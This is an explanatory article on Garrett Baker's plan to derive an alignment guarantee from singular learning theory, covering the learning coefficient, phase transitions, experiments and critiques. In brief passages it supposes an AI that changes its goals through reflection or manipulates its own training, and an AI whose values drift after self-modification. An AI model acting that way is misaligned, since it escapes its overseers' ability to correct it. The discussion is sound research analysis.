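# Garrett Baker on singular learning theory and AI alignment

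## Background: Baker's posts and the theory they use

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different parameter settings can give the same function. Neural networks are models of this kind. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over some twenty years with his students and collaborators. In the early 2020s, a group around Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, began to apply it to deep learning. Garrett Baker then took it up for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. In posts on the forum LessWrong from October 2023 on, he proposed that SLT could lead to a theorem relating the values an AI learns to the values a human brain learns.

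Baker lists in his résumé two spells in ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. John Wentworth supervised him in the summer of 2022, and Murfet and Jesse Hoogland from January 2024. In between he worked independently. Under education the résumé has textbooks and online courses, with Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* still in progress, and Baker says openly in his posts that he was learning the mathematics as he wrote. These are the posts that matter here, with dates for the 2023 posts from the index page LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory*:

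- 25 October 2023: Baker's *My hopes for alignment* lays out the whole plan, from a theory of learning to a guarantee about values.
- 1 November 2023: kave, in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, questions Baker about that plan. kave is a LessWrong user, and Baker's answers contain most of the formulas discussed below.
- Late 2023: kave and Baker talk through Baker's first experiments on critical periods, stretches of early learning in which poor input does lasting damage to the final ability.
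- 14 December 2023: Baker's *Epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory* is a more polished account of the same experiments. It was also his application to the MATS stream on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training.
- 2024: Baker's *Neuroscience and Alignment* argues that alignment researchers should study the brain, because it is a working example of a system with human values.
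- 9 July 2024: Baker (2024), in *What and Why*, seeks funding to carry developmental interpretability over to reinforcement learning.

Baker at first dismissed the theory. In *My hopes for alignment*, he recalls going to a conference on it in Berkeley, trying some of its methods with poor results, and deciding that it was elaborate mathematics with little connection to real systems. He changed his mind because of a weekend project in which Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob measured one of the theory's central quantities in small networks trained on modular addition.

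### Singular models

A statistical model is a family of functions, and each setting of the parameters picks out one of them. For example, the model f(x) = abx has two parameters, a and b. The function depends only on their product, so the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6x. If either parameter is zero, the function is zero for every x, so all the points on the two axes of the (a, b) plane give the same function.

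A regular model has no such redundancy. Baker's definition has two conditions: the map from parameters to functions is one-to-one, and the Fisher information matrix is positive-definite everywhere. That matrix records how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change of the parameters in each direction, and "positive-definite" means that every direction has some effect. A model that fails either condition is singular. The model abx fails both. Its Fisher matrix is proportional to

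[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ]

and the determinant, a²b² − (ab)², is zero at every point. Wherever one stands in the plane, there is a direction of movement that leaves the function unchanged. At the origin all four entries are zero, and no small step has any first-order effect.

Much of classical statistics needs the two conditions. One standard result, asymptotic normality, is that the posterior (the probability distribution over parameters given the data) approaches a narrow Gaussian around the best parameter as data accumulate. But if the true function is zero, the model abx has no single best parameter, and its posterior spreads out along a cross.

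Neural networks are singular for two reasons. The simpler and less interesting one is a scaling symmetry. A ReLU unit outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights leading into the unit and halving the weights leading out doesn't change what the network computes. In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet calls such symmetries boring. They hold across the whole parameter space, and if they were the only ones, a statistician could factor them out and proceed as usual.

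The amount and kind of redundancy differ between parameter settings, as even abx shows. The settings that give 6x form a smooth curve, with one free direction at each point. The settings that give the zero function form two crossing lines, and where they cross, you can change a or b without changing the function, but not both at once. In a large network, different ways of solving the task come with different redundancies, and Murfet describes the trade-off between redundancy and accuracy as the heart of the theory.

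### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, λ, puts a number on this redundancy. Baker usually calls it the RLCT, for real log canonical threshold, its name in algebraic geometry. To define it, take all the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best achievable, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of ε, and λ is the exponent:

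V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

up to a possible logarithmic factor. A large λ means that good settings become scarce quickly as the standard rises, so the parameters need precise tuning. A small λ means that many settings do nearly as well as the best one.

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Its loss rises like a sum of d squares near its single best point, so the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a d-dimensional ellipsoid with width proportional to √ε. The ellipsoid's volume is therefore proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2). For example, a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1.

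The model abx has two parameters but a smaller λ than a regular two-parameter model. If the true function is zero, the excess loss is proportional to (ab)², so the good settings are those with |ab| below about √ε. Inside a square around the origin, their area is proportional to √ε times a factor that grows like log(1/ε). The exponent of ε is 1/2, half the regular value. If ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the regular model keeps 1 per cent of its good settings and abx keeps somewhat more than 10 per cent.

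Murfet's rule of thumb is that if the loss near a solution looks like a sum of D squares, λ there is D/2, however many parameters the model has. A ten-parameter network may have one solution where the loss looks like a sum of ten squares (λ = 5) and another, with higher loss, where it looks like a sum of eight (λ = 4). He adds that this is not the definition of λ. In the one-parameter model f(x) = a²x, with a true function of zero, the excess loss is proportional to a⁴ and λ is 1/4, which is not D/2 for any whole number D. This is why Baker describes λ as a measure of complexity rather than a count of the parameters in use.

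### Free energy and generalisation error

A Bayesian learner gives each parameter setting a weight: its prior probability, multiplied by a factor exp(−n × loss) for how well it fits the n samples seen so far. Now divide the parameter space into regions, called phases, each of which stands for one kind of solution. The posterior probability of a phase is proportional to the total weight inside it, and the free energy F is minus the logarithm of that total. The phase with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Baker gives kave the approximation

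F = nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the best setting in the phase, and the leftover terms grow no faster than log log n.

The formula follows from the definition of λ. Settings whose loss exceeds the phase's best by much more than 1/n have almost no weight. The rest have a weight of about exp(−nL) each and fill a volume V(1/n), which is about n^(−λ). The phase's total weight is therefore about exp(−nL) n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is nL + λ log n. In a regular model the second term becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to compare models.

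This assumes that the samples come independently from one fixed distribution and that the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the best setting. It also assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, which is not true of networks with ReLU units. Finally, it assumes that n is large. Murfet stresses this last assumption to Filan, saying that nobody knows all the lower-order terms and that in a real system they could be big enough to keep the predicted behaviour from ever appearing.

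A second formula concerns the error on new data. Baker gives the expected generalisation error of a phase as

G = L + λ/n

so that a more complex solution pays a penalty that fades as data accumulate. This too assumes a large n, and new data from the same distribution as the old. "Expected" means an average over possible datasets, and the predictions in question are averages over the whole posterior within the phase. A trained network makes its predictions from one parameter setting, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly. *My hopes for alignment* concedes that SLT copes poorly when no setting does, and calls this an open problem.

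Each new sample raises the free energy of a phase by exactly the loss of the phase's predictions on that sample. The generalisation error is therefore the average rate at which free energy grows with n. The two formulas are consistent with this, since the derivative of nL + λ log n is L + λ/n.

### Two kinds of phase transition

Baker takes his definitions of a phase transition from Murfet, who distinguishes two kinds. In a Bayesian phase transition, the bulk of the posterior moves abruptly from one region of parameter space to another when the number of data points, n, reaches a critical value. As n grows, the nL term in the free energy formula outgrows the λ log n term, so accuracy counts for more and simplicity for less. The posterior would already be concentrated in a phase with both lower loss and lower λ, so it can only move to one with lower loss and higher λ. In *My hopes for alignment*,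 Baker notes another type of transition, in which λ falls while some other quantity rises, and says there are several candidates for that quantity.

A dynamical phase transition happens during a single training run. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, changes the parameters in small steps computed from batches of data. The run stays for some time under the influence of one critical point of the loss, where the slope is zero, and then comes under the influence of another. In the clearest cases, the loss curve has two plateaus with a drop between them.

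The mathematics above covers only Bayesian transitions. Baker tells kave that SLT has no good way of talking about the training process, "only the addition of data". To connect the theory to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data, he assumes that gradient descent behaves like sampling from the posterior. Murfet tells Filan that the step from one kind of transition to the other has no rigorous justification so far. It is a guess that experiments can test.

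### A worked example, and the remark about double descent

Suppose a model has two phases. Phase A is simple and less accurate, with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10. Phase B is complex and more accurate, with a loss of 0.48 and λ = 40. The two formulas, with natural logarithms, give these values:

| Samples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Expected error of A | Expected error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
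| 1,000 | 569 | 756 | 0.510 | 0.520 |
| 1,500 | 823 | 1,013 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 5,000 | 2,585 | 2,741 | 0.502 | 0.488 |
| 14,360 | 7,276 | 7,276 | 0.501 | 0.483 |
| 20,000 | 10,099 | 9,996 | 0.501 | 0.482 |

B generalises better than A from n = 1,500, which is the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss (30 / 0.02). The posterior favours A until about n = 14,360, so for nearly 13,000 samples it favours the solution that does worse on new data. Around that point, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B within roughly 500 samples, and the expected error drops by almost 0.02.

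Double descent is the pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the amount of data, the size of the model or the length of training increases. *My hopes for alignment* lists it among the facts that SLT can explain after the event. In the dialogue, Baker tells kave that the theory also predicts that it will happen when the posterior switches phases before n reaches Δλ/ΔL, the point from which the new phase generalises better. The learner would then jump to a solution that is temporarily worse on new data, so test error would rise at the jump and fall again later.

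In the example, the switch comes at a sample size of 14,360, while Δλ/ΔL is only 1,500. This is the reverse of the order Baker's condition requires, and choosing other numbers would not change it. Setting the two free energies equal gives n = (Δλ/ΔL) × ln n. Since ln n is greater than 1 for any n above 2.7, the switch always comes later than Δλ/ΔL. With these two terms alone, Baker's condition is not met at any sample size where the formula is meaningful.

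The neglected terms could not make the posterior switch from A to B before B generalises better. The posterior leaves A when A's free energy overtakes B's, which requires A's to be growing faster. Adding a constant to either free energy doesn't change the difference in growth rates, ΔL − Δλ/n, which is positive only once n has passed Δλ/ΔL. A term that varies with n, such as the log log n term, could in principle move the switch a little below that value. But generalisation error is the growth rate of free energy, so the same term also shifts the point at which B starts to generalise better. Wherever A's average free energy overtakes B's, the next sample must add more to A's than to B's, so B is already the better predictor.

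Averaged over datasets, the mechanism Baker describes does not produce double descent in a Bayesian learner, so the claim that the formulas in the dialogue predict it fails. An unusual dataset might still trigger an early switch, and the argument does not cover networks trained by SGD, where researchers observe the pattern. In *Epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory*, Baker suggests that each further pass through the training data may act like a drop in temperature, meaning the randomness of the sampling. If so, temperature might drive double descent over the course of training, and changing the batch size should produce it too. He lists this among the experiments still to be done.

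## Baker's case: from a theory of learning to a guarantee about values

Baker bases his case on the fact that human brains and machine learning systems both learn. A theorem that limited how far a system's goals can differ from a human's would be a guarantee about alignment.

The theorem he is after appears in a footnote to *My hopes for alignment*. It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has an architecture, a reward model and a training environment, and each ends up with a system of values. The values need not take the form of a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. If V_A and V_B stand for the two value systems and d for a measure of the distance between them, the theorem has the form

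d(V_A, V_B) ≤ ε

A small distance means that Bob and Alice try to achieve similar things. To use the theorem, Baker would let Alice be a very ethical human and solve for the reward model and environment that bring Bob's values close to hers. He also wants the method to work for a wide variety of Alices, in the hope that they include real people.

The quantities in SLT are loss, sample size and the learning coefficient λ. None of them refers to values, and the theory doesn't define V or d. Baker therefore has to connect λ to values, and he sketches most of that connection in his dialogue with kave.

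### From architecture to algorithm

The argument starts with the network's architecture, which determines the map from parameters to functions. That map determines the geometry of the good parameter settings, and the geometry determines λ. If training behaves like Bayesian sampling, the free energy formula links λ to the solution training finds.

Baker's chain leaves out the training data. In the comments below the dialogue with kave, one reader points out that the same network can have a different λ on different data, and kave admits overlooking this. Another reader says that the architecture determines which redundancies are possible and the data select one of them. For example, the model f(x) = a²x has a λ of 1/4 when the true function is zero. If the true function is 4x instead, the excess loss near a = 2 is roughly proportional to (a − 2)², so λ is 1/2. A designer who wants to influence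 λ can therefore change the data as well as the architecture.

The step from λ to a particular algorithm is the least developed. Baker tells kave of informal arguments that modularity, the division of a network into largely independent parts, lowers λ. He also mentions informal arguments that symmetries from the loss function give a lower λ to algorithms that store information mainly in dot products and linear operations. He expects theorems to follow.

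If the claim about modularity is right, the effect could be large. The free energy formula gives odds of n to the power Δλ between two algorithms that fit n samples equally well. With 1,000 samples, a modular algorithm whose λ is lower by 2 would be a million times more probable than its rival. But a loss only about 0.014 lower would cancel the rival's disadvantage, so a general preference for modularity predicts little unless the losses are also known.

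Many different algorithms can also share the same λ, so λ alone doesn't identify the algorithm. Baker's example of how to proceed is work by Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues on a toy network. They find the solutions where the slope of the loss is zero, calculate λ for each, and determine which has the lowest free energy at a given n. This requires a list of candidates, which in the toy network are simple geometric figures. For Baker's theorem, the candidates would be whole systems of values, and SLT doesn't help list them.

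### Three tasks, and the place of brain emulation

kave divides the plan into three tasks, and Baker accepts the division:

- **Prediction:** work out the details of the algorithm that a given training set-up produces.
- **Inversion:** design a set-up that produces the desired kind of values in an AI that still performs competitively.
- **Matching:** understand the human algorithm well enough to compare the AI's with it.

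Baker is most confident about prediction, which he describes as more or less the mission of developmental interpretability. He expects inversion to be harder because it seems to him a less natural question. A firmer reason is that some algorithms may have no practical training set-up that produces them. Matching depends on advances in whole brain emulation, the detailed computer simulation of a particular brain. Baker doesn't say whether he thinks matching is harder than inversion.

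Others have since taken an interest in inversion. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper that draws on SLT, argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the distribution of training data, which indirectly shapes a network's internal structure. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly proposes to turn the factors that influence learning into "levers of control". These are reasons to work on inversion, but they fall well short of showing that anyone can choose a network's values in advance.

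For matching, Baker imagines that researchers would first use the theory to find situations in which a model will go wrong, then look at how the brain copes with such situations and copy the relevant parts. In the comments to the dialogue with kave, he says he wants AIs to make decisions for the same reasons humans do. But he also thinks an AI smarter than humans must make some of its decisions for different reasons. The match can therefore cover only the values, which assumes that one can separate them from the rest of the brain's workings.

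In *Neuroscience and Alignment*, Baker hopes that this separation is possible. He argues that if it isn't, other approaches have a problem too, because every computation in the brain would be necessary for human morality, and an AI that did less than simulate a whole brain would be missing something essential. This is a good argument against methods that try to give an AI human values by ordinary training. It is a weaker argument against trying to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from people, because a corrigible AI does not need human values. Baker grants in the comments that an AI with very different values might still be corrigible.

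Baker says in *My hopes for alignment* that brain emulation alone would probably be enough to solve alignment, and that full success with it would make SLT unnecessary. He has two reasons for pursuing both. The first is that an emulated person might not be able to become superintelligent easily or quickly while keeping the same values, which is a plausible doubt. The second is that progress on either emulation or SLT reduces the amount needed on the other, because partial knowledge of the brain could be enough if the theory of learning were strong. This second reason requires the theory to apply to brains.

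### Why matching behaviour is not enough

Baker would not be satisfied with an AI that does what a person would want in every training situation, because the AI may represent its aims in a different form than the person does. He calls the form in which aims are represented the value format.

His first illustration, in the dialogue with kave, is about architecture. In a recurrent circuit, the output feeds back in as input. Brains have far more recurrence than transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Perhaps recurrence inclines humans to care about how they and other people feel, while a transformer comes to value things that look good as input to a transformer. Teaching such a model human goals would then take a lot of data. The model might link its rewards to the cheerful tone of what people write rather than to their state of mind. Baker says he doesn't expect this particular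 story to be true.

In his second illustration, humans explicitly maximise expected utility, and the AI follows rules of thumb that different situations trigger. The AI learns to approximate one person's utility function with these rules, and for a long time the two agree. Then both discover that souls do not exist. The person, who cares about souls, concludes that the only hope is that our world is a simulation inside another world that has them, and so tries to break out. The AI has no rule that leads to this conclusion. One of its rules amounts to making the humans in front of it smile, so it treats the escape plan as a waste of resources.

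kave replies that what Baker needs is for good behaviour to carry over to new situations, and that matching formats may be only one way to get it. Baker agrees. The story is a good reason to distrust agreement in training, but it doesn't show that a shared format is necessary.

Baker later argues that a proof about an AI's behaviour may not be enough, because small errors can compound. Suppose the proof shows that the AI acts within ε of the behaviour that is optimal under a person's utility function. If the AI then modifies itself, including its values, the error can grow. For example, an error of 1 per cent that grows by a tenth with each modification passes 100 per cent within 50 modifications. This is a fair objection to behavioural guarantees, but Baker's own theorem also allows a gap of ε. He would have to show that a shared format keeps the gap from growing, and so far he only expects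 that it would.

### The comparison with Vanessa Kosoy's programme

Baker takes the idea of a guarantee from Vanessa Kosoy, an independent alignment researcher trained as a mathematician. In a passage Baker quotes in *My hopes for alignment*, she defines regret as the difference between the utility an algorithm can expect and the utility it could expect if it knew its environment from the start. A regret bound is an upper limit on that difference. For example, if total regret after T steps is at most √T, the average regret over 10,000 steps is at most 0.01 per step. If the utility reflects what people want, a regret bound is to some extent a guarantee of alignment. Baker would like to prove such bounds for real deep learning systems.

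Such bounds are hard to get when mistakes are permanent. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) has an example with two possible environments. In one, action A puts the agent in a good state forever and action B puts it in a bad one forever. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out safely, so no algorithm has a useful regret bound for both. Baker's guarantee would face the same problem if it covered an AI that can do irreversible harm.

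Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. One part of it, infra-Bayesianism, addresses the problem that the world is too complex for any agent to have a complete and correct hypothesis about it. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and can leave some questions open. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes repeats her example of a hypothesis about an endless sequence of bits, which states that every odd-numbered bit is zero and leaves the even-numbered bits entirely open. The agent chooses the policy with the best result in the worst case that the hypothesis allows. SLT also has trouble when no available hypothesis is complete and correct, but Baker is betting that it will still work because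 neural networks learn well despite this limitation.

Kosoy also proposes an approach to alignment called Physicalist Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would identify the agents in that universe and pick out its user, for instance by the close causal loop between the user and the AI. It would then infer the user's utility function and choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the hypotheses. Kosoy describes the proposal as informal so far.

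Baker has two complaints about Kosoy's theory. One is that it accumulates assumptions without testing them on working systems, since nobody has built agents of the kind she studies. The other is that it assumes values are a utility function and makes success depend on that assumption. Baker would rather derive the format of values from how brains develop. If several utility functions fit a person's behaviour, he thinks knowledge of the brain is a better guide to the right one than a general preference for simplicity. He admits in a footnote that he hasn't looked deeply into some of the infra-Bayesian results.

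Kosoy has answers to both complaints, though she was not replying to Baker. On assumptions, she says in comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that she simplifies the problem as much as she can while keeping some of the core difficulty, then relaxes the assumptions. For example, one of her algorithms needs a human adviser whose most likely action is always the best one, while a later algorithm only needs an adviser who sometimes takes the best action and never makes an irreversible mistake. She also argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that data without a theory are a poor guide to new scales and new kinds of system. She values proofs because they reduce the problem to checking the assumptions.

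On utility functions, Kosoy points out that people recognise their own irrational behaviour as irrational and often change it. She takes this to suggest that they have real preferences, along with limited computing power or noise. She adds that anyone who asks whether an AI is good is already treating humans as having fairly well-defined values. These are reasonable grounds for using utility functions as a model, but they don't settle which function a given person has. Baker's complaint has some support on that point. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely, but according to a later note in the same article, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may hold.

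The two programmes are closer than Baker's criticism suggests. Kosoy lists deep learning theory among her research directions and mentions SLT as an interesting approach, and her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes Watanabe's book. She told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that she doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody has a good theory of why it works, and that she hopes to integrate such a theory once it exists. She also thinks deep reinforcement learning already satisfies regret bounds, but that the right prior and the rate of convergence are missing. SLT might supply these.

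Baker needs a theory of agents, which Kosoy is trying to build. His theorem measures the distance between the values of a human and those of a network, so he needs a definition of values that applies to both. He hopes to get this definition by studying the brain. But to find values in a brain, a researcher must first have some idea of what counts as a value, and that is a question for a theory of agents. Kosoy lists a newer paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, that extends this kind of guarantee to models with sets of probability distributions.

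### Reflection, ontology shifts and meta-values

A guarantee about the values that training produces may not last, because an AI that starts to reflect on its goals might change them or manipulate its own training. Baker shares this worry and tells kave that he doesn't trust SLT or any other theory to predict the harm from self-modification. His answer in *My hopes for alignment* is to get the right values into the AI early, keep them there throughout training, and prepare the rest of the system before reflection begins.

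Baker argues that reflection needs special care. An AI that makes a mistake about the world will usually run into evidence against it, but if a mistake in reflection changes what the AI cares about, experience and further thought may not correct it. Preparation is therefore necessary, but Baker doesn't have a method for it yet. He also expects human-like values to survive reflection, because humans mostly go on pursuing human values. This is a hope, and he says nobody will know until they have seen the values in question.

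One commenter on *Neuroscience and Alignment* doubts that human values would survive a large increase in ability. The commenter compares the brain's moral reasoning to a puddle, which always fits the hole it is in, and argues that social life and the brain's limited size help shape human morality. The same reasoning in a brain 357 times larger might reach different conclusions. Baker replies that most people would still not want to kill their friends and family for something meaningless, though he allows that he could be wrong. He considers what determines a person's values a technical question that needs no deep philosophy. But he concedes that brain size could matter, and present-day humans provide no evidence about minds that much larger.

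An ontology is an agent's basic picture of what the world contains, and an ontology shift is a change in that picture, such as the discovery that there are no souls. Since people state their values in terms of an ontology, a shift can leave an AI and a human with different values even if they agreed before. Baker mainly hopes that meta-values, meaning values about how one's values should change, will determine the outcome. He also hopes for a definition of values that works across many ontologies. In the dialogue with kave, he is less worried about such shifts because humans seem to cope with them.

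Baker illustrates meta-values with a person who would avoid falling in love with a Nazi because they know it might turn them into a Nazi too. Two agents with the same ordinary values but different meta-values would reflect differently and end up wanting different things. kave points out that the AI would need the right meta-values and no others, since an additional one could override those it shares with humans. Baker thinks this may be less of a problem than it seems, because ordinary values and meta-values are probably the same kind of thing. If so, an AI with human values would also have human meta-values. His evidence is that he doesn't seem to use a different faculty when he decides what his values should be. Introspection is weak support for this, and Baker says that most changes in people's values don't happen by choice.

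### Help to AI capabilities

A theory that explains deep learning could also help people build more powerful AI. Baker concedes to kave that his work probably speeds up AI progress, but he gives several reasons for thinking the effect is small. SLT is about twenty years old, and the people who improve AI systems have mostly ignored it in favour of scale. It describes how networks behave but does not give straightforward advice on how to improve them. Baker also intends to focus his own work on values, so that any uses it has will be mainly in alignment. He cites the Wright brothers and the Manhattan Project as evidence that a few committed people can develop an idea before others take it up.

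These arguments depend on conditions that would change if the research succeeded. kave notes that Baker must first develop a general theory of reinforcement learning, and that companies badly want reinforcement learning to work better. Baker admits he had forgotten to consider this, though he doubts that it makes much difference. Lack of interest protects the work only while the theory has few practical uses. The inversion task would give it one, because a method for choosing the algorithm that a network learns would help anyone who wanted a more capable system. Kosoy takes this risk more seriously. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she gives it as one of two reasons for assigning deep learning theory a low priority, and she advises researchers who pursue it to be ready to withhold results.

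## Does the theory describe what gradient descent learns?

In his argument to kave, Baker assumes that gradient descent behaves like sampling from a Bayesian posterior. Liam Carroll, who wrote an introduction to SLT for LessWrong, is more careful. He says that the posterior favours accurate solutions with a low λ, but answers "We don't know yet!" to the question of whether SGD finds them too. Experiments on this question rely on a way to measure λ in a trained network.

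### How to estimate λ

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nobody can measure the volume of good parameter settings directly. Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei devised a substitute. A sampler starts at the trained parameters w* and takes small steps that combine the slope of the loss with random noise, while a tether pulls it back towards w*. The estimated learning coefficient is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*)

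where β is the inverse temperature: the larger nβ is, the closer the walk stays to low loss. If the loss near w* looks like a sum of D squares and the tether is weak, the average excess loss is D/(2nβ). The estimate is then D/2, in line with Murfet's rule of thumb.

The method can be noisy. Baker writes in *My hopes for alignment* that, as far as he recalls, his early attempt to apply SLT failed because the quantity he was estimating varied too much to correlate with the other quantity in the project.

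### The modular addition study

Rimsky and Vaintrob had more success in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, their October 2023 hackathon project. Their networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. This is a good test because researchers already knew that such networks solve the task with circuits that arrange the numbers around a circle, so one can calculate what λ should be.

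Rimsky and Vaintrob define their coefficient as an effective dimension, which is twice λ as defined above. For a network with a single circuit, the theory gives an effective dimension of 4p. In networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons, their estimates rose in a nearly straight line with p, at about 8p, or twice the predicted value. They had expected to be off by more than a factor of ten. They suggest that the factor of two arises because the solutions in the sampled region run at least two circuits. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so the straight line is better evidence for the theory than its slope.

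They also trained networks on random tables, which have no rule to learn and can only be memorised. Up to p = 25, the estimate was almost exactly 0.8p², the number of training examples, plus a constant. At p = 25, the estimate was about 500 for memorising, compared with about 200 for learning the rule. The fit was worse for larger tables, but they think bigger networks would restore it.

So λ̂ can distinguish a rule from a lookup table using only the training data, but it does not identify the algorithm in any detail. At p = 53, different runs learned between four and seven circuits, yet their λ̂ estimates were within about 10 per cent of each other. Rimsky and Vaintrob count this as a success, since simpler measures based on the curvature of the loss would give either zero or a number proportional to the number of circuits. It is also a limitation for Baker, who wants to infer the algorithm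 from λ.

A plot of λ̂ during training excited Baker most. He wrote that it shows exactly the fall in loss and rise in λ that SLT predicts at a phase transition. A reader of the study was less sure, because test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but the reader could not find the start of generalisation on the λ̂ curve. The curve did steepen, but the falling training loss alone might explain that. Estimates in the middle of training are also less reliable, because the network is not yet at a minimum. Rimsky and Vaintrob had to confine the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient to keep it from drifting toward lower loss, and they call the result ad hoc.

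Baker's reading also implies the wrong direction of change in λ during grokking. If a lookup table has a higher λ than the rule, a network that memorises first and generalises later moves to a lower λ at about the same training loss. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) treat grokking this way, as a move between competing solutions with near-zero loss, and derive exact formulas for λ in quadratic networks that learn modular arithmetic.

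The free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner would not stay in the memorising solution, because that solution has the same loss as the generalising one but a higher λ, and so a higher free energy at every n. The delay must come from something the formula leaves out, and gradient descent is the obvious candidate. Vaintrob later commented that one cannot explain why networks sometimes memorise modular addition without distinguishing SGD from Bayesian sampling. The study that convinced Baker is therefore good evidence for the estimator, but its task is a poor example to cite for his assumption about gradient descent.

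### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues compared SGD with Bayesian learning in the toy network that Baker uses as his example. Their paper, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, is about networks that store more features than they have dimensions. With two hidden dimensions, each feature is a point in the plane, and some solutions arrange these points as regular polygons. Chen and colleagues showed that the λ of each polygon determines when the posterior moves from one polygon to another as n grows. They then trained the model with SGD and found that the same polygons shape its path. Both SGD and the posterior move from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity.

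This is the best support for Baker's assumption, though some of the agreement is unsurprising. Any method that follows the slope slows down where the slope is close to zero, whatever λ is there. The rise in λ along the path in both cases is the informative part. Chen and colleagues present this only as evidence for a conjecture about how SGD learns.

In larger systems, nobody can list the critical points. Murfet proposes the more modest test of estimating λ near the solutions before and after a jump in training. If n is large and the later solution has lower loss and higher λ, there should be a Bayesian phase transition between them. The test can't show that SGD made the jump for the same reason.

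### Skalse on generalisation

Even if SGD did sample from the posterior, SLT might not explain why networks do well on new data. Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that generalisation is only a mystery when the training data are few compared with what the network could express. Classical theory already shows that any well-behaved learner generalises given unlimited data. The mystery is why a network learns a simple function when many functions fit a small dataset, but SLT's main theorems are about large datasets.

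Skalse also argues that λ measures the wrong kind of simplicity. It depends on how the model's parameters represent a function, so a function can have a low λ without being simple in any ordinary sense. His example is a 15-parameter model of polynomials, but a one-parameter model also shows this. In the model f(x) = a²x, as above, λ is 1/4 for the zero function and 1/2 for 4x. In the model f(x) = (4 − a²)x, these values are swapped. If both functions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner will prefer the zero function with the first model and 4x with the second, and SLT describes both learners correctly.

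SLT therefore guarantees good generalisation only relative to the model's own inductive bias, and Skalse calls this "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". An explanation of deep learning would have to show that the inductive bias of neural networks suits real data. Skalse would look for that explanation in the map from parameters to functions.

Murfet accepted much of this. He separated two questions: how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, and why neural networks do so on natural data. He thought SLT nearly answers the first, apart from doubts about finite n and SGD. He said existing results were far from answering the second, since they covered only a few kinds of network, such as shallow ReLU networks and deep linear ones. But he argued that SLT reduces the second question to the clearer one of why neural networks have a low λ on natural data. Skalse agreed that this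 was a real step, though he expected more from his own approach.

Murfet also said he valued SLT less for explaining generalisation than for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in training. Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there. Murfet responded to the point about large n by saying that only experiments can show when the formulas are accurate, and that the formulas had worked surprisingly well at small n in the toy model.

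Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, mostly disputed how Skalse's approach was classified. He thought it was closer to deep learning in practice, but he would count it as part of SLT because it also studies singular models. He thought it might even yield upper or lower bounds on λ. He suggested a new title for the post, saying roughly that deep learning researchers want something SLT does not currently provide.

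The exchange weakens Baker's statement to kave that SLT explains why neural networks learn so well. It matters less for his plan, which depends on predicting what a network will learn, whether or not that is simple by anyone else's standard. If training favours some solutions because of how the network represents them, Baker wants to calculate that preference. But Skalse's argument means that he can't rely on λ to favour sensible values. He would have to calculate λ for the actual network and data.

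### Older accounts of simplicity bias

You can get much of the intuition behind λ without algebraic geometry. If each parameter is stored with limited precision, you can count the parameter settings that give each function. Functions with more settings are more probable before any data arrive, and if these tend to be the simple functions, the network has a simplicity bias. *My impression of singular learning theory* simplifies the theory along these lines and asks whether the full version predicts anything more. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) relates the theory to earlier ideas about how the volume of a minimum affects generalisation and how easily training finds it.

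SLT adds to the counting argument in three ways. It includes parameter settings that come close to giving a function, which are numerous near a singularity, as well as those that give it exactly. In SLT the simpler solution's advantage grows with log n, whereas a count gives it a fixed advantage, so the two accounts place phase transitions at different sample sizes. And λ̂ can be computed from one trained network, while nobody could count the settings for every function a large network can represent. How much the first two differences matter depends on whether SLT's formula holds at realistic sample sizes.

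### Finite data and inexact singularities

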